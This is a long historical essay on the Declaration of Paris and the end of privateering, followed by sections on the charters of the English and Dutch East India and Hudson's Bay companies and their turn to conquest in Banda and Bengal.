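Britain gave up the most in the second article. In a war with France, for example, its navy could no longer take French sugar from a Danish ship. In return, the first article abolished privateering, the weapon that a country with a weak navy was most likely to use against British trade.

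A country that wanted to join had to accept all four articles. The United States had spent decades seeking the neutral rights in the second and third, but could now get them by treaty only if it gave up privateering. Lemnitzer (2014) writes in *That Moral League of Nations Against the United States* that the aim was to isolate the Americans and then force them to accept the ban.

The plan did not depend entirely on American consent. A privateer needed friendly ports where it could take on supplies, shelter its prizes and have a court rule on them. In his earlier article *That Moral League of Nations against the United States* (2013), Lemnitzer argues that the Declaration ended privateering by closing most of the world's ports to privateers. According to Crawford, forty-five countries eventually joined. An American privateer could still sail, but it would have had few places to take its prizes.

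Critics had long objected to privateering's abuses and its harm to trade. Their objections made abolition easier to defend but do not explain its timing, since Britain had heard them in 1823 and refused to abolish privateering. Lemnitzer's account fits the dates much better, because by 1856 Britain had a specific enemy in mind and something to offer in exchange.

Some British politicians soon regretted the bargain because it limited the Royal Navy's captures. The Spectator (1919) noted that the government had never submitted the Declaration to Parliament for approval, and members of the House of Commons raised withdrawal in 1866 and 1867. American diplomatic papers published by the State Department report a further debate in 1875, in which a speaker claimed that the general feeling of the House in the earlier debates had favoured leaving. Britain nevertheless remained a party to the Declaration.

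### Why the United States refused

President Franklin Pierce had already given the American objection in December 1854, when he rejected a Prussian suggestion that all countries renounce privateers. He thought a ban would favour countries with large navies, even though it applied equally to all. Suppose two countries have a thousand merchant ships each, but one has a hundred warships and the other has ten. If neither may use privateers, the first can hunt merchant ships with ten times as many vessels as the second.

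Pierce could have answered this by building a bigger navy, but Americans of his time thought large standing forces were expensive and dangerous to liberty. He also found the humanitarian case for the ban inconsistent, because a ban meant to protect private merchants from war would stop privateers from taking their ships but still let warships do so.

In July 1856 his secretary of state, William Marcy, followed this objection with an offer to give up privateering if the other powers added a clause exempting the private property of enemy citizens at sea, except contraband, from capture by warships. This clause became known as the Marcy amendment. Marcy also answered the charge that privateers fought out of greed by pointing out that naval officers and crews received prize money too.

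France, Prussia and several other countries supported the amendment, but Britain resisted it. James Buchanan became president in March 1857 and suspended the talks because he thought the amendment did not protect American trade from blockades close to shore. The proposal nevertheless remained official American policy for half a century.

Marcy's position was self-interested, but it was more than an excuse for keeping privateers. He was offering to abolish privateering licences and also to exempt merchant ships from capture, after which nobody would have paid to fit out a privateer. Britain wanted to abolish only the licences.

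### From the Confederacy to The Hague

The Declaration's first big test came in 1861. Lemnitzer observes in *The Declaration of Paris and the American Civil War* (2014) that both sides fought the war under the Declaration's rules, though neither had signed it. The Confederacy invited shipowners to attack Northern trade. Abraham Lincoln's secretary of state, William Seward, suddenly offered to join the Declaration without the Marcy amendment. He hoped its members would treat the Southern states as still part of the Union and so bound by the ban on privateering.

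Britain accepted, but added that it was not taking on any obligation that would affect the conflict inside the United States. The British foreign secretary later explained that Britain did not regard the Confederacy as a party to the Declaration, so the South could keep using privateers. Seward withdrew the offer.

Lincoln's government also prosecuted captured Confederate privateersmen as pirates, who could be hanged. It did not recognise the Confederacy as a state, so it regarded Confederate letters of marque as invalid. The jury in New York could not agree on a verdict, but federal prosecutors won convictions in Philadelphia.

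Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, threatened to do to Union prisoners whatever the North did to his privateersmen, and his officials chose hostages by lot from among captured officers. Lincoln's government gave way, treating the privateersmen as prisoners of war and eventually exchanging them for Union soldiers, as the Emperor Norton Trust's *Recovering Emperor Norton's 1861 Proclamation Against Privateering* recounts. Their letters of marque protected them in the end, as Kidd's had not protected him, because the Confederacy also held Union prisoners.

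Confederate privateering faded anyway. Britain and other European powers closed their ports to the prizes of both sides, and the Union blockade made it hard for privateers to bring prizes into Southern harbours. This fits Lemnitzer's argument that access to ports mattered more than the signatures of the countries at war.

Attacks on merchant ships continued, however. A few cruisers of the Confederate navy drove much of the North's merchant shipping from the sea. They could burn the ships they captured, whereas a privateer who burned a prize lost his pay. The Declaration had helped to make commerce raiding unprofitable for private investors, but governments could still do it at public expense.

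Congress authorised Lincoln to issue letters of marque in 1863, partly as a threat to persuade Britain to stop its shipyards from building Confederate warships. He never used the power. The Congressional Research Service attributes this to his main strategy at sea, the blockade, which naval ships acting together could carry out better than privateers choosing their own targets.

Prussia also tested the ban in 1870, when it was at war with France and had a much weaker navy. It had signed the Declaration and could not license privateers, so it invited shipowners to lend vessels to a volunteer navy, with crews under naval discipline and a reward for destroying French warships. France protested that this was privateering under another name. The plan came to nothing, but it exposed a gap in the Declaration, which banned privateering without defining it.

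The United States kept to the ban in its war with Spain in 1898, although neither country had joined the Declaration. It announced at the start that it would not use privateers. Its naval crews still received prize money, which Congress abolished the following year when it brought naval pay roughly into line with the army's.

In 1907 delegates from forty-four countries met for the Second Hague Peace Conference. To address the gap Prussia had exposed, their seventh convention listed what a government had to do before using a merchant ship as a warship. The government had to place the ship under its direct authority and immediate control and take responsibility for it. The ship needed a commissioned naval officer in command and a crew under naval discipline, and the government had to publicly add the ship to its list of warships.

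Under these rules, private owners could still supply ships but could not decide how to use them. This is close to the first section's distinction between supplying war and authorising it. The delegates did not settle whether a government could convert a merchant ship into a warship on the high seas, where it might pass as a harmless trader one day and stop other ships the next.

Nearly every other naval power accepted the convention, but the United States again refused. Its delegates had instructions to secure the protection of private property at sea that Marcy had wanted. Twenty-one countries voted for their proposal, and eleven, including Britain, France, Russia and Japan, voted against it. The rest abstained or did not respond, and the proposal failed.

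By then the original American reasoning was out of date. The United States had a large navy and a shrunken merchant fleet, the reverse of its situation under Pierce. Alfred Thayer Mahan, the country's leading naval strategist, had lobbied President Theodore Roosevelt to keep the right to capture enemy trade, because it could now work to America's advantage. Crawford concludes that the government held to its old position mainly to avoid seeming inconsistent.

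### What binds the United States today

The United States has never joined the Declaration of Paris or the 1907 convention on converted merchant ships. Its traditional reason for staying out was its insistence that private ships and cargoes should be safe in wartime. It could hardly insist on this after 7 December 1941, when it ordered its submarines to attack all Japanese shipping without restriction.

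In 1961 the United States ratified the United Nations Convention on the High Seas, whose definition of a warship came from the 1907 rules. A warship must belong to a state's naval forces, have a commissioned officer in command and carry a crew under naval discipline. A privateer does not meet these conditions, so Crawford holds that the United States gave up privateering by implication. He notes that nobody seems to have remarked on it at the time.

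This argument has a weakness, because defining warships is not quite the same as promising never to license private ones. A lawyer defending a new letter of marque could say that the convention only denies a privateer the legal status of a warship. But that status gives a ship the right to stop and search others, and without it a privateer's captures would be difficult to defend.

Neal argues more broadly from customary international law, the rules that bind countries because they have long followed them and believe they must. No major power has used privateers for well over a century, so he thinks the ban now binds even countries that never signed it. The usual counterargument is that a state can exempt itself by objecting consistently while a custom is forming. Neal considers this weak because the American objections were few and rested on the lack of a strong navy. The Center for Maritime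 Strategy's *The Case Against Letters of Marque* adds that the United States has obeyed the ban in every war since 1856.

The U.S. Constitution still gives Congress the power to grant letters of marque, and a treaty cannot take that power away. The Supreme Court has observed that the Constitution places "no restrictions" on that power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Letters of Marque and Reprisal (Part 1)* (2025). If Congress passed one of the recent bills to revive letters of marque, American courts would apply the new law over the earlier treaty, even though the United States would be breaking its international obligations.

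The holder of such a letter would have no similar assurance outside the United States. Mondaq's *Could There Be Modern Pirates in the US* warns that a foreign navy might arrest American privateers and try them as pirates, and that privateers sued for attacking an innocent ship could probably not claim state immunity.

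## What the company charters of 1600 to 1670 granted

Company charters eventually granted far broader powers than letters of marque did. The English East India Company's first charter gave it a trading monopoly, but the company did not receive powers of war and government until decades later.

### A trading monopoly, 1600

Elizabeth I granted the Company's charter on 31 December 1600 to the Earl of Cumberland and 215 knights, aldermen and merchants. British History Online reproduces an official abstract of each clause. For fifteen years no other English subject could trade with the East Indies without the Company's licence. Anyone who did forfeited his ship and cargo, half to the Queen and half to the Company, and stayed in prison until he gave a £1,000 bond not to do it again.

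Most of the other clauses concern commerce. The Company paid no customs duties on its first four voyages. It could export £30,000 in foreign coin or bullion on each voyage, provided that the Mint coined at least £6,000 of it first. It could buy land and use a common seal. Its members could also make rules consistent with English law and punish offenders with fines or imprisonment, but only to govern the Company's own people.

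Commentators disagree about whether the charter also allowed war. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* says the Company could wage war with the Crown's ships from 1600. *Charter of the East India Company*, a commentary on the document's opening lines, says the English company was at a disadvantage because, unlike the Dutch company, it had no explicit powers of war and diplomacy.

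The abstract supports the second view. Its closest thing to a military clause lets the Company send out six ships and six pinnaces (small, light vessels) with 500 sailors each year, unless the royal navy is putting to sea. That clause gives the navy first claim on ships and sailors, and does not mention fighting. An abstract can omit things, but it would be odd for this one to omit a power to make war when it lists the three ports from which the Company could export silver.

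The abstract mentions no power to make treaties either. Earlier that December, the Company's organisers were discussing what letters to ask the Queen to write to the rulers of the lands where they hoped to trade.

### Article 35 of the Dutch charter, 1602

The States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, chartered the Dutch East India Company on 20 March 1602. The charter's preamble describes a friendly union that several rival trading companies agreed to after the States General invited them to consult, but *The Rise of the Company-State* says that officials compelled them to merge. It traces the company's sovereign powers to a single article, number 35, among clauses about business organisation.

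Article 35 of the Dutch East India Company's charter let the company make contracts with princes and rulers, in the name of the States General, in order to build forts. The company could also appoint governors, keep armed forces and install judges. The English text is from *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (Reynders and Gerritsen, 2009).

The article does not expressly allow the company to declare war, although Thomson and many others say it had that power. Some histories also say it could coin money, but no clause in the text grants that right. The company did have soldiers, however, and another clause allowed it to recover losses "by those means that are most appropriate" if anyone cheated or mistreated its people. A commander on the other side of the world could interpret that wording very broadly.

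The charter was more precise about the Spanish and Portuguese, whom it treated as enemies. If their ships attacked and the company captured some of them, it deducted the cost of its own damage and shared the rest with the state and the Admiral. Admiralty officials reviewed the capture, and anyone who objected to their decision could appeal to the States General. Privateers followed much the same procedure. The state could not use the company's ships, cannon or ammunition without the company's consent.

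### What Charles II added, 1661 to 1677

The English East India Company caught up under Charles II, whose charter let it send out warships, men and ammunition for its defence and choose their commanders. The title of the company's *The East-India Companies charter* dates the charter to 3 April 1661.

The 1661 charter also let the Company "continue or make peace" with non-Christians, as *Corporate Sovereign Awakening* quotes it. The Hudson's Bay Company's 1670 charter has almost the same clause, but with the wording "continue or make Peace or War", so the 1661 clause very probably covered war too.

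The 1600 charter let the Company punish people who broke its rules. From 1661, a new charter also let the governor and council of each settlement judge everyone who worked for the Company "or that shall live under them", in civil and criminal cases, according to English law. *Selected Documents on Eighteenth Century Anglo-Indian Legal History* stresses that this applied to residents of any origin. An Indian weaver who had never worked for the Company could therefore be tried in its courts if he lived in one of its towns.

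Charles had acquired Bombay from the Portuguese as part of his wife's dowry. By 1669 he had passed it to the Company, with "full and absolute Dominion, and Sovereignty" over the port and island. According to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening*, this was the first time the word "sovereignty" appeared in the Company's charters. In 1677 the Company gained the right to mint its own money.

### Hudson Bay, 1670

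The charter that Charles signed on 2 May 1670 combined nearly all of these powers. Its full text is in Hudson's Bay Company (2004). It made Prince Rupert, the king's cousin, and seventeen others the "true and absolute Lords and Proprietors" of the lands around the waters inside Hudson Strait, for ever. The grant excluded land already held by English subjects or "any other Christian Prince or State". It made no such exception for the Indigenous nations living there, whom the charter mentions as people to trade with.

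The company could make peace or war with any non-Christian prince or people near its forts, based on what would be "most for the Advantage and Benefit" of the company and its trade. The charter did not require it to ask the king first or to claim that the war served England. The limit to non-Christians presumably protected the king, since a company war against the French could easily have become his own.

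Another clause let the Hudson's Bay Company "right and recompense themselves upon the Goods, Estates or People" of anyone in the region who injured it. This looks like the medieval letter of marque, except that the company did not need to apply to the king after each loss. If someone robbed one of its storehouses, its officers could decide who had done it, value the loss and seize that much in furs.

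| | English East India Company, 1600 | Dutch East India Company, 1602 | Hudson's Bay Company, 1670 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 15 years, renewable | 21 years | For ever |
| Territory | None; Bombay by 1669 | None; forts by contract with local rulers | Lands around the waters inside Hudson Strait |
| Monopoly | English trade with the East Indies | Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope and through the Strait of Magellan | English trade inside Hudson Strait and with places reached from there |
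| War | None; armed forces from 1661, with war on non-Christians very probably included | Armed forces, but no clause on declaring war | War on non-Christians |
| Treaties | None; peace with non-Christians from 1661 | Contracts with rulers, in the state's name | Peace with non-Christians |
| Courts | Punishment for breaking company rules; all residents from 1661 | Company appoints judges | All employees and residents |
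| Coinage | None; from 1677 | None | None |
| Who could revoke it | The Crown, on two years' notice, if the charter proved unprofitable to crown and realm | No clause; it expired unless renewed | No clause |
| What the state received | Customs duties after four voyages; half of intruders' forfeited goods | 25,000 pounds (of 40 groats each), which it invested in the company; customs duties; a share of captured ships | Half of intruders' forfeited goods; duties on supplies; two elks and two black beavers whenever the monarch visited |

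The English companies' rights were less secure than these clauses suggest. In 1690 Parliament enacted its own revisions to the Hudson's Bay charter (*The HBC Charter Comes Home*, Canada's History). The East India Company lost its charters when it missed the first quarterly payment of a tax that Parliament had placed on its stock. An early printed account reproduced by Linguistic DNA says that this default made the charters "absolutely Void in Law". The Company obtained a new charter on 7 October 1693 that restored all its former grants. Parliament could thus end the grants by attaching a condition that the Company then broke, even though, as some historians correctly note, the charters' wording did not allow Crown or Parliament simply to revoke them.

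### Who answered to whom

The English East India Company's members elected a governor and 24 directors, then called "committees", in the first week of July each year. The directors chose the ships, the cargoes and the agents who went out with them. For its first twenty years the company worked from the house of its governor, Sir Thomas Smythe, with a permanent staff of six, according to *Everything old is new again*, by the Australian barrister Farid Assaf. It raised money separately for each voyage and divided the profits when the ships came home, which would have made it hard to fund a permanent army.

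Agents abroad answered to the directors and posted bonds before they left, from £500 for the most senior rank to £100 for the most junior. In February 1669 the directors wrote that they acted by the king's authority and that the people under them "act by ours".

The Hudson's Bay Company had a similar structure, with a governor and a committee of seven whom the shareholders elected every November and could remove for misconduct. Each £100 of stock carried one vote, and investors with less had to pool their holdings to cast one. The committee appointed the governors overseas and could keep the fines that its officers collected there "without any Account" to the king.

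Dutch shareholders had much less say. The charter named the first directors, who belonged to regional chambers. When a seat fell vacant, the remaining directors proposed three candidates and the provincial government chose one. The chambers sent delegates to a central board of seventeen, and Amsterdam supplied eight of them, one short of a majority. If the board could not agree on something important, the States General decided. An ordinary investor could attend the public audit after ten years and withdraw his money, but he could not vote a director out.

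The Dutch state also kept some control over the company's officers in Asia. Governors, judges and soldiers swore loyalty to the States General as well as to the company. The States General had to ratify the appointments of governors, who could bring it their complaints about the company. Fleet commanders had to give it a written report when they returned. The two English charters had no comparable controls. Most of the Dutch controls, however, depended on a ship reaching home and on an officer telling the truth about what he had done.

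### The people the companies governed or fought

None of the three charters gave a remedy designed for the people the companies would rule or attack. The closest was the Dutch appeal over captured ships, which covered only property taken at sea. Dutch governors could complain to the States General, but the charter gave no similar right to the people living around their forts.

Under the Hudson's Bay Company's charter, if someone appealed against a sentence from one of its courts, the company's officers could ship him to England as a prisoner and hand him over to the company itself for punishment.

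The charter also contained a standard corporate clause allowing the company to sue and be sued in any court. In principle, an injured outsider could use a clause like that to sue a company, much as the victims of the privateer Scourge later sued her owners in New York. The Nawab of the Carnatic, a ruler in south-eastern India, did sue the English East India Company. The company held part of his territory as security for a loan, and he asked the Court of Chancery to make it account for the rents and profits.

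The case came before the court in 1791, and the court eventually dismissed his claim. As Assaf explains, the court accepted the Company's argument that the dispute arose from a treaty between two independent sovereigns, over which an English court had no jurisdiction. The Company used its corporate status to own property and enforce contracts, but in this case it escaped liability because the court treated it as a sovereign.

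### A body politic or an accidental ruler

Philip Stern has argued since 2008 that the Company was a political body from its foundation, with its own institutions and its own ideas about law, obligation and good government. It ruled in Asia while remaining a subject of the English Crown at home. Historians had long described it instead as an "accidental and unwilling" sovereign, a firm of merchants that came to rule Bengal after its victory there in 1757.

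Much of the evidence comes from the decades after 1661. The Company issued its own charter creating a town corporation at Madras, with aldermen from every community in the city. A street-cleaning roll from 1678 lists the city's taxable inhabitants. In 1689 the directors told their council in Bombay to care about revenue as much as trade, because "'tis that must make us a nation".

The Company also had to defend its monopoly in court. In 1682 it had the Admiralty stop the ship of Thomas Sandys, an English merchant who planned to trade in Asia without a licence. Sandys replied that the monopoly was void. At the trial in 1683 and 1684 the Company argued that it, not the Crown, maintained the forts, soldiers and diplomacy that made the trade possible. The defence answered that such powers made the Company "a sort of republic for the management of trade".

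The Company won, but on grounds that favoured the Crown. The court held that the king alone had power over this trade, as he did over war and peace, so the Company's rights came from him. Two years later the Company's directors took the view that the sovereignty of Crown and Parliament extended only to England, Wales and Berwick-upon-Tweed.

These documents are very hard to reconcile with the accidental view. Long before 1757 the Company ran courts and a mint, collected taxes and held an island. Stern's claim that it was a political body from the start is weaker for the years before 1661. The powers granted by the 1600 charter were mostly commercial, and its phrase "body corporate and politick" was the usual legal term for a corporation. The fact that the Company ran Madras and Bombay also does not show that its directors planned to conquer Bengal.

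*Corporate Sovereign Awakening* takes a middle position, based on the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. It finds that the Company treated its sovereignty as a privilege from Crown and Parliament until it conquered Bengal, and only then as a right of its own. That may describe the general trend, but the directors who put the limit of the Crown's authority at Berwick were already claiming something close to such a right seventy years before the conquest.

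## How the East India companies turned to conquest, 1603 to 1772

None of the early charters told a company to conquer anyone. But the Dutch company was fighting almost from its foundation, and one of its first windfalls came from a ship that a Dutch captain had attacked without permission.

### The Santa Catarina

Early on 25 February 1603, the Dutch captain Jacob van Heemskerck attacked a Portuguese merchant ship, the Santa Catarina, in the Strait of Singapore. Its crew surrendered by nightfall. The following year, the ship and its cargo sold at auction in Amsterdam for more than three million guilders, or about £300,000.

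Heemskerck had sailed for the United Amsterdam Company, one of the firms that merged into the Dutch East India Company in 1602. According to *Grotius on Prize and Booty* (van Ittersum, 2006), his directors had forbidden him to use force except in self-defence or to recover losses, and a planned attack on a passing merchant ship seemed to meet neither condition. He also had no privateering commission. The English captain James Lancaster, who had taken a Portuguese ship in the Strait of Malacca a few months earlier, had one from England's Lord High Admiral. Even a Dutch commission would have been legally doubtful, because the Dutch were rebels against the king of Spain and Portugal and did not gain legal independence until 1648.

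In September 1604 the Amsterdam Admiralty Court condemned the ship and awarded her jointly to the directors of the new company and to Heemskerck and his crew. Heemskerck therefore shared in three million guilders even though he had apparently ignored his orders, which may have encouraged other captains to take such orders less seriously.

The directors also wanted to win over foreign governments, since the kings of France and England had recently made peace with Spain. Through a friend, they asked Hugo Grotius, then a little-known lawyer in The Hague, to write a defence. They hoped for a short, angry pamphlet and sent him twelve sworn statements and three diary extracts about Portuguese cruelty. Grotius instead spent two years writing a treatise of 163 leaves on the law of war.

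He gave two justifications. One was that Heemskerck had acted as the agent of an independent Dutch state in its public war against Spain and Portugal. This could persuade only readers who accepted that the Dutch had an independent state, and few foreign statesmen did.

The other justification did not depend on a state. Grotius argued that natural law gives every free people the right to trade and to sail the seas. Someone whose rights have been violated should normally go to a judge, but where there is no effective judge, as on the high seas or in countries with weak courts, a private person may enforce the law himself. By the same reasoning, a company of merchants may fight a just war, even against the agents of a sovereign state, and take the enemy's goods as compensation.

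The facts of the case fitted this argument badly. Grotius admitted that the Portuguese had never harmed Heemskerck, his crew or his cargo. He relied instead on harm they had done to others, such as seventeen Dutch sailors executed at Macao, who had worked for Heemskerck's employers. Heemskerck had therefore judged a dispute in which he was not the victim, carried out the sentence himself and kept part of the fine. According to *Hugo Grotius in Context*, Grotius based much of his theory of natural rights on Heemskerck's own justification for the attack.

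Grotius did not apply freedom of trade evenly either. He drafted letters in which the directors promised allied rulers in Asia the company's military support and asked them to sell their spices only to the Dutch. In 1609, at the directors' request, he published the treatise's chapter on freedom of the seas as *Mare Liberum*. The rest stayed in manuscript until the nineteenth century.

### Nutmeg and the conquest of Banda

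The Banda Islands are seven small islands about 2,000 kilometres east of Java. In 1600 they produced most of the world's nutmeg, along with mace, a spice from the same fruit. The islanders grew little food and traded their spices for rice from Java and cloth from India, so they needed merchants to keep coming.

The Dutch company established a fort on the island of Nera in 1609 and another on Pulo Way in 1616. That year, one of its admirals, Jan Lam, signed a treaty with representatives of the islanders. They promised the company all their nutmeg and agreed not to trade with its European rivals or with Asian merchants such as those from Makassar. *Treaties, Trade and Violence* identifies this as the company's standard form of treaty. It was an extraordinary commitment for the Bandanese, because the merchants they had to turn away supplied their food.

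The English East India Company also wanted nutmeg and had made its own treaties. *Debating Natural Law in the Banda Islands* (van Ittersum, 2016) describes how officials of the two companies sent each other written ultimatums. They appealed to freedom of trade, contracts with the islanders, just war, conquest and actual possession, and switched between these arguments as the situation changed. Each side understood the other's arguments well but thought its own were stronger.

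In 1621 Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the Dutch company's governor-general in Asia, invaded Great Banda, where most of the nutmeg grew. His men arrested 44 chiefs they suspected of plotting to kill him, questioned them on the rack and executed them. They deported about 800 people to Batavia, the company's headquarters on Java. Many others fled to the mountains. Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Banda Lontor* states that hunger and hardship there caused more deaths than anything else, and that an unknown number escaped by boat.

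Estimates of the death toll vary enormously. The most widely repeated, that about 14,000 of 15,000 Bandanese died, seems to go back to the historian Willard Hanna, who wrote in 1978 that about a thousand of perhaps 15,000 people had survived within the islands. His figure excludes anyone who survived elsewhere, but later writers often treated everyone missing as dead.

Hsu's *The Perkeniersstelsel* (2021) finds further problems with Hanna's numbers. Hanna gave no source for the thousand survivors. The figure of 15,000 dates from 1599, when Banda was a busy free port, and it may include foreign merchants waiting for the wind to change. The Dutch had also blockaded the islands for years before the invasion, so the population may already have fallen.

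The company's letters give much lower figures. Coen reported 1,200 Bandanese killed and captured, and Martinus Sonck, the first Dutch governor of Banda, reported 1,615. Hsu argues that Sonck had no reason to play down the killing, because colleagues were accusing him of staying out of the fighting. But Sonck could not have counted people who starved in the mountains or drowned at sea. A press article that Histori Bersama translated puts the dead at 2,500 or more, including deaths from starvation, with only 480 of 14,000 islanders left on Banda. Several thousand deaths seem likely, but the evidence does not support 14,000.

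Historians also disagree about whether to call the conquest a genocide. *Genocide in the Spice Islands* (2023), a chapter in a Cambridge history of genocide, calls it one. Hsu objects that by July 1621 the Dutch were trying to drive the remaining fighters out rather than hunt them down. Some refugees returned in 1622, and the company gave them the legal status of freedmen.

The Dutch historian Marjolein van Pagee uses the word genocide but thinks the attempt failed. In *Preface of the Indonesian translation of Banda* (van Pagee, 2024), she recalls that three descendants of the Bandanese told her their ancestors had left before the invasion and that a community with its own written history still lives on the Kei Islands. This is good evidence against the story of near-total extermination. It is less relevant to whether Coen meant to destroy the Bandanese as a people, which is the central question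 under the modern legal definition of genocide.

The company divided the nutmeg groves into plots and gave them to Dutch settlers, who had to sell everything they produced to the company. Enslaved people did most of the work, and the system lasted until 1873. The nutmeg supply seems to have recovered almost at once. Two ships loaded 72,320 catties in 1622 (a catty is a little over half a kilogram), more than the company shipped in 1638.

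Coen's actions appalled some of the company's officials, but others thought he had found an effective solution (Waasdorp 2023, reporting on the historian Tristan Mostert's research). Two Dutch accounts from 1622, probably by senior company men who had come home, criticised the beheading of the chiefs and the treatment of prisoners, and one warned of bad publicity. Coen left office in 1623, but the company made him governor-general again in 1627.

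Coen's case differed from Heemskerck's because he was pursuing the directors' policy. A biography of Coen that van Ittersum cites stresses that they had long wanted a monopoly of the spice trade. Tighter control from Amsterdam might therefore have changed his methods but not his aim. The company later used similar methods in the west of Seram, a larger island nearby. By 1655 it was scattering the few people left there among households on other islands so that, in one senior official's words, they would "lose their own name all the more".

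### The English company and the Mughal Empire

In 1691 the English directors wrote that local revenue enabled the Dutch to secure "their soveraigne state in India", and they wanted an army and government of their own funded in the same way.

They could not yet get one by force. Banda was a group of small islands that depended on imported food, while the Mughal Empire ruled most of India and had a vast army. The English company went to war with the Mughals in the late 1680s and lost badly. The emperor Aurangzeb let it resume trading only after its envoys asked for his pardon and paid a fine. For the next half-century it operated in the empire under imperial licences.

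The licences were also useful in London. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* describes how the directors told their agents to obtain them in the Company's name, not the English nation's. The directors could then say that the Company's government, rather than England's, had jurisdiction in Asia.

The Company established itself at Calcutta, in Bengal, by 1690 and built Fort William there. The emperor Farrukhsiyar granted it a new trading licence in 1717, and about ten years later Bengal provided 70 per cent of the Company's trade. This trade made the Company rich but also dependent on the nawab, the governor who ruled Bengal in the emperor's name.

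### Plassey, Buxar and the diwani

In 1756 a new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, attacked Fort William and took Calcutta. Robert Clive, an officer of the Company, recaptured the city in January 1757 and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June. Clive had about 3,000 men against the nawab's 50,000 or so. Some two-thirds of Clive's men were sepoys, professional Indian infantry in the Company's pay.

Clive had largely arranged the result before the battle. He had promised to make Mir Jafar, the nawab's commander-in-chief, the new nawab, and most of the Bengali army had secretly changed sides. Rain also soaked the nawab's guns, while Clive's men kept theirs under tarpaulins. Assaf recounts that Clive had also deceived a go-between in the plot. Clive later told the House of Commons that with the Company's existence at stake, it was right "to deceive so great a villain".

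Mir Jafar became nawab but depended on the Company's soldiers. The Company later removed him and, in 1763, agreed with the Dutch company that he should return while the English Company kept real control. Clive told the directors that a nawab in name was useful because other Europeans might refuse to pay revenue to a rival trading company.

In 1764 the Company's army won another battle, at Buxar, against an alliance that included the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II. The following year the emperor signed the Treaty of Allahabad, which granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Legally, the Company collected these taxes as an official of the emperor it had defeated.

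In a speech to Parliament in 1769, Clive openly called the Company the sovereign of a country larger than France and Spain combined, with twenty million subjects, an income of five to six million a year and an army of fifty thousand men. He had reasons to exaggerate, and his twenty million is twice Srivastava's figure for the population that the Company began to tax in 1765.

### How each war paid for the next

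The Company had fought its earlier wars mostly over ports and trading rights. Bengal gave it land revenue, which could pay for a permanent army. In 1765 Clive urged the directors to bring their three European regiments up to a thousand men each immediately, because Indian princes would now assume that the Company's ambitions had no limit. He called this the only way to secure "Riches and Stability".

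An army large enough to protect the Company's revenue also alarmed its neighbours, which gave the Company a reason to enlarge the army further. Within two years of receiving the diwani, the Company was at war with Mysore, in southern India.

A conquest that looked profitable could take many years to recover its cost, as an invented example shows. Suppose a province yields £1,000,000 a year after the costs of collection and its garrison costs £600,000, leaving the Company £400,000 to pay to shareholders or spend on more troops. A neighbouring district would yield £300,000 a year and cost £200,000 to hold, so taking it looks like a gain of £100,000 a year. The Company soon recovers the cost of the war if the ruler surrenders after one battle, but it needs fifteen years if he fights for three years and the war costs the Company £500,000 a year.

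The official who starts that war may leave before the Company has to pay for it. Clive received a fortune from Mir Jafar after Plassey, and Parliament later investigated his wealth but cleared him. A governor in Bengal could collect gifts from a grateful ruler within months, while the shareholders paid for a long war. The directors could do little to prevent this, because a letter and its answer took ten months. They could punish an official afterwards, but that meant disowning a victory that had made the Company richer. Heemskerck's employers had faced the same choice in 1604 and had accepted the money.

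The British government soon had a share of the profits as well. In 1767 the directors argued that the public had no claim to the revenues of Bengal, as distinct from the profits of trade. After a parliamentary inquiry, the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, and the government left the question of ownership open. The payments gave ministers who might have restrained the Company a financial interest in its success.

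The Crown's forces were also fighting beside the Company's. When Crown lawyers considered in 1757 how to divide the spoils, their advice implied that the king and the Company were fighting separate wars at the same time. In 1769 the Crown asked the Company to give the commander of a royal ship bound for India a vote on its governing councils there. The Company's powers came from the Crown, but its directors refused. They allowed him to join discussions about war and peace only when the king's own forces were involved.

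### The Bengal famine

The rains failed in Bengal at the end of the 1760s, and by 1770 people across the province were starving. The Company, which now controlled the revenue, cancelled very little of the tax it was owed. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal soon afterwards, told the directors that the Company's collectors had used violence to keep revenue up.

Nobody had taken a census before the famine, and historians' estimates of the death toll differ by millions. Historians broadly agree that drought caused the harvest to fail, but disagree about how many people would have lived if the Company had reduced its demands. They also disagree about how much the Company raised food prices by buying grain for its soldiers, and how much its employees' private dealing added.

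The effect of the tax alone is hard to work out. A farmer might harvest 100 sacks of rice in a normal year, sell 40 to pay his tax and keep 60. If he harvested 50 in the drought and had to pay the same tax in money by selling at the old price, he would keep only 10. If the price had doubled by the time the collector came, he would need to sell only 20 and would keep 30. He might survive on 30 sacks, but a weaver or a landless labourer, who had to buy rice at double the price, might not. Historians would need to know local prices, payment dates and who died to say how much of the suffering the tax caused.

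None of this excuses the Company for continuing to collect revenue, though it had a strong financial reason to do so. The revenue paid for its troops and the annual £400,000 to the government. A ruler who needed the goodwill of the people of Bengal might have accepted less revenue in a bad year, but the Company's directors answered to shareholders in London. The Company still fell into a financial crisis, and within three years of the 1767 agreement it could no longer make its payments to the government.

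### What the Company's minutes record

Conquest also seems to have changed how the Company understood its own authority. Srivastava traced the change through the minutes of 16,740 directors' and shareholders' meetings held between 1678 and 1795.

People at the time did not use the word "sovereignty" consistently, so she read the minutes for the language the directors did use. She found that they usually claimed sovereignty by talking about the Company's "rights". She counted a discussion of sovereignty whenever the subject was an item on the agenda.

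Srivastava's chart of directors' meetings between 1750 and 1775 has peaks around peace agreements with the French in 1753 and 1765, dealings with the Dutch company in 1761, and the grant of the diwani. The highest peak is in 1773, when Parliament passed a law to regulate the Company. She argues that "war awakens sovereigns", meaning that negotiating peace forces each side to say what it rules and by what right. In an earlier war, the English and French companies had secretly agreed to divide territory and exchange prisoners, much as two kings might have.

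The timing of most peaks fits her argument, but the largest followed a threat from Parliament rather than a war. A simpler reading is that directors talked about their rights whenever someone might take them away. The chart also begins in 1750, so it cannot show by itself that the directors thought differently in the 1680s.

Srivastava's evidence for a change over time is the wording of the Company's petitions. Petitioning Parliament against a rival company in 1698, the directors spoke of their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". When they petitioned against Parliament's plans for India in the early 1770s, they spoke only of rights. Srivastava takes this to mean that the Company had stopped regarding its authority as a favour from Crown and Parliament and now claimed it as its own.

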